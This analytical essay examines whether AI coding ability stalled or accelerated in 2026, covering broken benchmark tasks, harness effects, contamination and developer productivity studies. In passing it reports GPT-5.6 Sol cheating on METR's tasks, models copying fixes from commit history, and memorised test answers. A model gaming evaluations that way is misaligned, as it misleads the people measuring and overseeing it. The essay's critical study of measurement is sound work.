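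Several causes other than the context window could explain the gains in coding. METR's original paper attributes them to greater reliability, adaptability to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. Epoch AI points to training on problems with answers that software can check. Marcus gives much of the credit to the tools around the model, such as code interpreters and harnesses. These explanations are compatible, since a model trained on checked attempts will also make better use of a tool that runs its code.

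Earlier growth in context windows, from 32,000 tokens to 200,000, probably helped coding agents a lot. In the example session from the first section, one round of reading files and running tests added 35,000 tokens. That is more than the larger version of GPT-4 could hold, so a modern agent could hardly have worked within that window. Beyond 200,000 tokens, most of the tasks used to test agents no longer filled the window, so more space could not raise their scores much.

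### Longer windows and lower scores

The models with the longest windows in late 2026 are not the best at coding. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, their makers report these results:

| Model | Window (tokens) | DeepSWE score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fern 0.1 | 10M | 44.2% | Mirendil |
| SubQ Savant | 4M | 66.4% | Subquadratic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 71.0% | Subquadratic |

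Sonnet 5.5 ranks above both start-ups' models, though it is a mid-range model from a company whose flagship Opus models have context windows of at most one million tokens. Subquadratic had an incentive to favor its own model, Savant, so its placing a rival higher makes the ranking more believable.

The gap between Fern and Savant is less reliable because the scores come from different companies. A score on a test like this depends on the harness as well as the model. A harness that runs the tests after every edit will catch mistakes that a simpler one misses, and allowing more attempts or a larger token budget also raises scores. Differences between versions of the benchmark could also affect the gap. Even so, 22 points is a lot for such differences to explain alone.

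Fern and Savant's lower coding scores may simply reflect less training. Both models come from small companies that have much less money for training than Anthropic and chose to compete on long windows. There may also be a real trade-off, since Subquadratic had to balance long tasks against short ones when it trained Savant's predecessor. But a comparison between companies cannot separate that trade-off from their other differences, so it doesn't show that long windows make models worse at coding.

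Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, is no better for this purpose. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, among OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its tasks are different, so its results can't extend the series from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In most of the charts, Anthropic's Fable and Opus models have about the same best scores as OpenAI's Sol and Astra, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower price. OpenAI chose the tests, so the charts may favor its models, but they suggest that by November 2026 the leading developers were competing as much on cost as on maximum scores.

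To isolate the effect of window size, a tester would have to run one model in one harness and change only the number of tokens it can keep. Savant would suit this test because anyone can pay to use it. A tester could cap it at 200,000 tokens, one million and four million, and give it coding tasks long enough to fill all three. If scores rose with the cap, that would show that longer windows help on tasks of that length. The same test on DeepSWE would mean little if a typical session fits in 200,000 tokens, because the model would then have the same text in its context at every cap.

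## When benchmark scores hide progress or overstate it

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Over about the same period, METR's 50% time horizon more than tripled between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both measures are supposed to track how well models do software work, but they diverge partly because a score also depends on the quality of the tasks, whether the model has seen them before, and the harness.

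### Broken tasks lower the maximum

Each SWE-bench task starts from a problem that the maintainers of a public Python project have already fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix. Software then runs tests the model can't see. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Because the maintainers wrote these tests to go with their own fix, a different but equally correct fix can fail.

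OpenAI tried to prevent this when it created the Verified set in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

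The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In one task, the model has to make a diagram-drawing program use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function named get_annotation, so a model that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails with an import error before its code is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For one of these tasks, the maintainers had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only the third.

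If no model can pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The slow six months then look quite different:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 74.9% | 80.9% |
| Tasks failed | about 125 | about 95 |
| Faulty tasks among them | 82 | 82 |
| Sound tasks failed | about 43 | about 13 |

The number of failures fell by about a quarter across all 500 tasks, but by more than two thirds across the sound ones. Even a perfect programmer could then have added only 2.7 points to the best score, so the graph would have looked flat.

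### Too few long tasks

METR had a different problem. Its tasks were sound but too short, and only five of the 228 would take a person 16 hours or more.

Suppose two models have horizons of 32 and 128 hours, and each model's odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. On a 16-hour task, the first has odds of 2 to 1 and the second 8 to 1. If all five long tasks take 16 hours, the first model will solve 3.3 of them on average and the second 4.4. The second model's horizon is four times as long, but it solves only about one more task on average, a difference that luck could easily hide.

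*Think Fast*, a set of 37 benchmarks for questions that a model answers without writing out any reasoning, has the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, whereas GPT-5.5 had saturated four. With so many scores near the maximum, the usual curve no longer fitted well. The analysis had to add ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate, so the estimate partly depends on the assumptions used to create them.

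The shortage of long tasks also made it harder to account for GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The lowest estimate would suggest a stall, since it is slightly below the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

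Excluding the runs removed all the data on several informative long tasks, so the 95% interval for the middle estimate spans 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. That seems reasonable, but because METR used the trend to interpret the model's result, the result can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

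Even with the longer tasks of METR's November update, the title that Kinniment and colleagues chose describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Test answers in the training data

The calculation for SWE-bench Verified assumed that no model can pass a faulty task. Some models did, apparently because their training data included the answers. The tasks and their solutions come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test material that gets into training data.

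In one task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 had this missing requirement from memory. Its written reasoning mentions that the web framework Django may have added the parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests will check the new behaviour.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce the maintainers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task from its identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

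Recalling a few fixes doesn't tell us how many points a model gained from them. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The best score on the whole test rose by only about 30 tasks in six months. Suppose the record-holder at the end of that period also passed 31 faulty tasks:

- If the record-holder at the start passed none, the number of sound tasks failed went from about 43 to about 44, and the whole rise came from faulty tasks.
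- If it had already passed the same 31, sound failures fell from about 74 to about 44.

OpenAI gives no such count for earlier models, so the six-point rise is consistent with either rapid progress on sound tasks or none. This is a good reason to stop using the test, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it.

### The dispute over Gemini 4 Argon

A developer can also raise a score without leaked answers by focusing on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. People in the industry call this benchmaxxing, and some Google employees suspected it in Argon.

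*Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) traces the story to a Bloomberg report of 30 September, the day Google unveiled the model. In Business Standard's reprint, *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, people with direct access to the project say that Argon performed worse when employees used it than it did on benchmarks, and struggled with certain coding tasks. One said it was not particularly good at front-end design, which covers how apps and websites look and feel. Two people familiar with the model thought benchmaxxing had affected it.

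Google replied that the model does not underperform in areas such as coding. An employee who works on model development said the company had "large consensus" that Argon was at the frontier, and denied that it struggles with messy real-world code. Other employees disagreed about whether Google had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Phonandroid's *Le nouveau Gemini à la traîne face à ChatGPT et Claude ?* notes that Argon ranked first on two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Vibe Code Bench, but that only a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists had access to it. The public therefore could not check these results at first.

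Google made the model generally available two weeks later, with a table of 19 comparisons. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, counts 13 in which Argon leads, one tie and five in which it trails. Google had measured Argon's score itself in ten of the comparisons. Argon's lead on the Vals Index was the only headline claim with an outside check, which confirmed a lead of 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its chart.

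The critics and Google could both be right. Software can much more easily check whether code works than whether a web page looks good. A model could therefore lead on DeepSWE and be mediocre at front-end design even if nobody had tuned it to the test. The Vals result counts against the idea that Google's scores are simply inflated. The employees were anonymous and gave no figures, so the size of the gap they noticed is unclear.

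### What the harness adds

The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% for Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The first, the Standard harness, works the same way for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at four of the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tested:

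| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored much higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000. The reasoning setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter because all the adapter scores were close to the maximum. Anyone who saw only the adapter scores might conclude that reasoning hardly helps.

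OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how a test harness can lower a model's score. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to interpret the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

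OpenAI did this without giving the model more context. It set the limit at 175,000 tokens, about a sixth of a million-token window. This limit is nearly the same as 175,000 characters because most of the text is grids with about one token per character. So the harness had made the model look much weaker than it was, and a longer window would not have restored the lost reasoning.

A widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, a gap of 55 points rather than 92.

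The other 37 points still matter to customers, because OpenAI's own products preserve reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize now reports both results, since one compares models under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. But the change of model doesn't account for all 92 points, because GPT-5.6 Sol also did far better with those features.

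### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. Scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which seemed to show that coding ability had not stalled.

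In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a software filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. A separate audit of the whole set, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

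These counts are hard to reconcile with the best model's score of 80.3%. If all 249 broken tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 66%. The model passed 587 tasks and only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

Some of those broken tasks were too easy because their tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers chose this fault more often than any other. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

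A model that scores well may also have had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of all past changes to its code.

#### What survives of the gain

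Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise, even on the least favourable assumptions. Take the engineers' higher count, and suppose that every task passed at the start was sound, while the best model at the end passed all 249 broken ones:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 23.3% | 80.3% |
| Tasks passed, out of 731 | 170 | 587 |
| Broken tasks among them, at worst | 0 | 249 |
| Sound tasks passed | 170 | 338 |
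| Share of the 482 sound tasks | 35% | 70% |

The number of sound tasks passed would still have doubled. The true increase is probably larger, because the first model surely passed some of the broken tasks that were too easy, and the last model is unlikely to have passed every impossible task.

Copying is harder to correct for, because it can affect sound tasks too. To cancel the remaining gain, the later model would have had to copy about half of its sound solutions (168 of 338) while the earlier one copied none. When OpenAI looked for contamination in February, it found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI was testing for memorized answers, so its results don't rule out models reading the answer in the commit history.

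Part of the rise could also come from a change of harness, since OpenAI does not say whether it used the same one for both scores. CAIS avoids this problem by running every model in a uniform setup. A series of scores from such a setup, using only the sound tasks and with the commit history removed, would give a much better estimate of the gain than 57 points.

SWE-bench Pro may have little room left to measure improvement. The best model failed 144 tasks, and by the engineers' count, all of them could be broken. If scores stop rising now, that won't be evidence that coding ability has stalled.

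### Checking a claimed plateau or leap

Readers can spot most of these problems if they know what to check. The table applies five checks to two claims. The first is that coding ability was levelling off by February 2026, because SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months. The second is that Astra jumped 92 points on ARC-AGI-3.

| Check | The plateau | The leap |
|---|---|---|
| How far is the latest score from the attainable maximum? | 2.7 points, if nobody can pass a faulty task | 0.1 points |
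| Is the test set fresh? | No, the tasks and solutions have been public for years | Fresher, since the scores come from semi-private games |
| Did the models use the same harness? | Not stated | No, and the gain is 55 points when they do |
| Did someone other than the developer run the test? | Developers usually report their own scores | Yes, ARC Prize did |
| Do unrelated measures agree? | No, METR's horizon more than tripled | Only partly, since the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual pace |

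A score this close to its maximum would level off whether or not models were improving, so the flattening doesn't show that ability had plateaued. Contamination also makes the test unreliable evidence of progress, so the case that ability was still rising depends on other measures, such as METR's.

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 is better supported. An independent tester measured a gain of 55 points in the same harness, which is still very large. But the benchmark consists of puzzle games, and ARC Prize itself says that their fixed rules and definite goals do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no comparable jump, so anyone judging by ARC-AGI-3 alone would have greatly overestimated how much models had improved in general.

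The last check is the hardest to apply because different measures can share the same weakness. METR's horizons, both SWE-bench tests and much of the Epoch index rely on tasks with answers that software can check. Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, even within computer science. Anthropic's internal index showed progress almost doubling in speed, but according to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR reportedly added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. When such measures agree, they are good evidence that models have improved at tasks that software can check, but field studies of programmers are a better guide to other work.

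## Whether the gains show up in real software work

If models have improved at programming as much as their scores suggest, the people who use them should be finishing a lot more software. Sceptics point out that these users are finishing only a little more. The usual reply is that other parts of the job were always slow too, and that companies take a long time to adapt them.

### From lines of code to finished programs

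*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the sceptics' best evidence. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer (such as Claude Code), and agents that take a task and work on it alone. The table shows output after a developer has adopted all three, as a multiple of the earlier level:

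| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

On these averages, a developer who used to write 1,000 lines of code a week and put out 10 releases a year would now write 17,300 lines a week and put out 13 releases a year.

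The researchers blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, merge it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two count equally at a given stage. With code X and human effort H, both starting at 1, the stage's output is then:

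Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it further. The number of releases is therefore a poor way to detect a stall in coding ability, because it would hardly change even if models became several times as productive.

The study does show larger gains with each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents. The results compare kinds of tool, so they can't show how much any particular model contributed, although the researchers found that the effects tracked the timing of major model launches.

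The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025. Their total use in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four marketplaces, and a growing share never reaches even a modest audience. Review can't explain either result, because these apps had already been released. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time to spend on apps, so total use might stay flat even if the new ones were better. The researchers did not count software that companies build for business customers or for themselves.

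### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that makes business software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may be unrelated to AI. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. They are more confident that adoption increased output than they are about the size of the increase. Other methods gave average effects between 14% and 42%.

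The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes both more than doubled, so the increase was not mostly routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that developers later reversed stayed flat. The researchers also call the merge rate essentially flat, though it slipped from 91% to 85%, which means that the share never merged rose from 9% to 15%. These rates say less about quality than they once did, because review itself changed:

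| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

A company that checks code less carefully can keep its merge rate up while accepting worse code. Reversals and follow-up fixes should then eventually increase. Neither had increased by April 2026, but code that works now and is hard to change later would not show up in either measure.

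The gains were also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request.

The period covers three Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The effect grew from 1.51 times three months after adoption to 1.99 times after nine, so it had not levelled off. But the records don't show which model each developer used, and the researchers could not separate better models from growing experience with the tools. When they tested their method on a made-up model release in August 2025, they found a jump as large as those for the real releases.

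Output per developer barely changed when the company announced its goal and took ten months to double, a delay that supports the reply to the sceptics. Reviewers' workload doubled too. In older parts of the codebase, adoption raised output by only 12%, which could be chance, compared with 44% in newer parts. Narayanan (2026) argues more generally in *What will be left for us to work on?* that factors beyond capability decide what happens when people deploy AI in the real world. Still, this company had unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so the researchers regard their result as an upper bound for the industry.

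*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports a decline in code review, based on public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over the period, even on code with no detectable AI involvement. They still reviewed about 80% of the code with no detectable AI involvement, and the typical review rate for AI-assisted code was eight percentage points lower.

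### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best-known evidence against AI tools is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. These tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed AI had made them faster.

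METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, by which time developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
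| New developers | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with AI when first measured and 82 minutes when measured again less than a year later. This apparent improvement is large but uncertain, because it is based on ten people and the two intervals overlap.

The second trial probably also understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change, though it thinks developers probably did get more out of AI by early 2026.

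TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much this matters. AI gave a 6% speedup across all tasks and a 12% speedup on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit. This fits METR's explanation, since the missing tasks were of that kind, but 12% is still far below the gains that developers report.

### What developers and companies report

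Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, while The Decoder put the share above 90%.

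Such a share is a poor measure of productivity because it doesn't show how much code there is in total. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 90% of her code. She might still write 100 lines while AI adds 900, for ten times as much code. Or she might write 10 lines while AI writes the other 90, for the same total as before. She might even be slower, if checking those 90 lines takes longer than writing them did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while pull requests per developer only doubled.

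The total amount of code is only a slightly better measure. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was a bit high.

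Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that an eightfold increase in code implies a much smaller increase in a researcher's output. If half of a researcher's time went on experiments, reading and meetings, and coding became eight times as fast, the same mixture of work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the time, a gain of 1.8 times. To reach eight times the code, people must also be writing code they would not have thought worth the effort before. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his modelling.

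Individual projects can be more impressive than averages. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and says he used AI to port 535,496 lines of it to the Rust programming language in 11 days. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than a team could write by hand. A port of this size is hard to dismiss as a benchmark trick, though Sumner has an interest in the story because Anthropic bought Bun in 2025.

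A port suits AI unusually well, though. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, so little of the work depends on deciding what to build, and existing tests can check much of the result. A faithful port also gives users the same features as before, so the line count doesn't measure how quickly the team could have added new ones. And since there is no earlier attempt to compare it to, the port doesn't show how fast models are improving.

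### A flat level, steady growth and acceleration

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that most people are debating whether AI has reached a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley are debating whether progress is exponential or faster than that. Evidence that would settle the second debate often turns up in the first. The table shows three invented models' task lengths in minutes:

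| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Steady growth | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Acceleration | 60 | 120 | 360 | 1,440 |

The middle row grows eightfold in 18 months, but that would disappoint someone who had forecast the last row, because it is only a third as much.

#### OpenAI's research tasks

Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal data, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, looks like evidence for the flat row. Naam estimates that from January to July 2026 the company's models could complete research tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time, and July was close to the average for the whole period. Even on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, they succeeded only 86% of the time. The benchmark trend would have predicted tasks of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

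In OpenAI's later figures, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The two findings are compatible. This can be checked by assuming that the 80% length was 15 minutes in both months and drawing a curve of METR's type from there through each month's figure for tasks of four to eight hours. For tasks of two to four hours, the curves give 24% in March and 46% in October, almost exactly the 23% and 46% that OpenAI reports. On those curves, the 50% length rose from about 56 minutes to about 130, doubling roughly every six months.

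So the models may have become much better at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones. That matters to users who want to hand over small jobs without checking them. It supports the sceptics on reliability, but it does not show that ability was flat. The doubling time is uncertain because it depends on OpenAI's data, and staff may have changed the tasks they gave the models.

The gap between real tasks and benchmarks also comes partly from differences in how people measure task time. An expert may do a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times. In November, Naam put the task length at 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, so even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave a three- or fourfold gap. Google's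 figure covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

#### Anthropic's pace

Anthropic has studied whether AI is speeding up its own development. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speedup from AI at less than twofold, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. That month, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

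This is evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but it isn't evidence of a stall. On Anthropic's scale, a factor of 1 means that progress continues at its old rate, and a stall would be a factor of zero.

Newer evidence has also weakened the finding. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and the confidence interval for its November estimate of 1.9 times includes 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration. The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. However, Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

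Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Even the lowest figure means slightly faster growth than before.

The cause is less certain than the growth. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training compute faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Staff estimates don't settle the question, because users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice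 as fast.

Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from models that customers can't use. Zvi says that among released models alone, there is a case for a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, and the study by Demirer and colleagues dates from May, so neither could reflect any acceleration driven by the internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.
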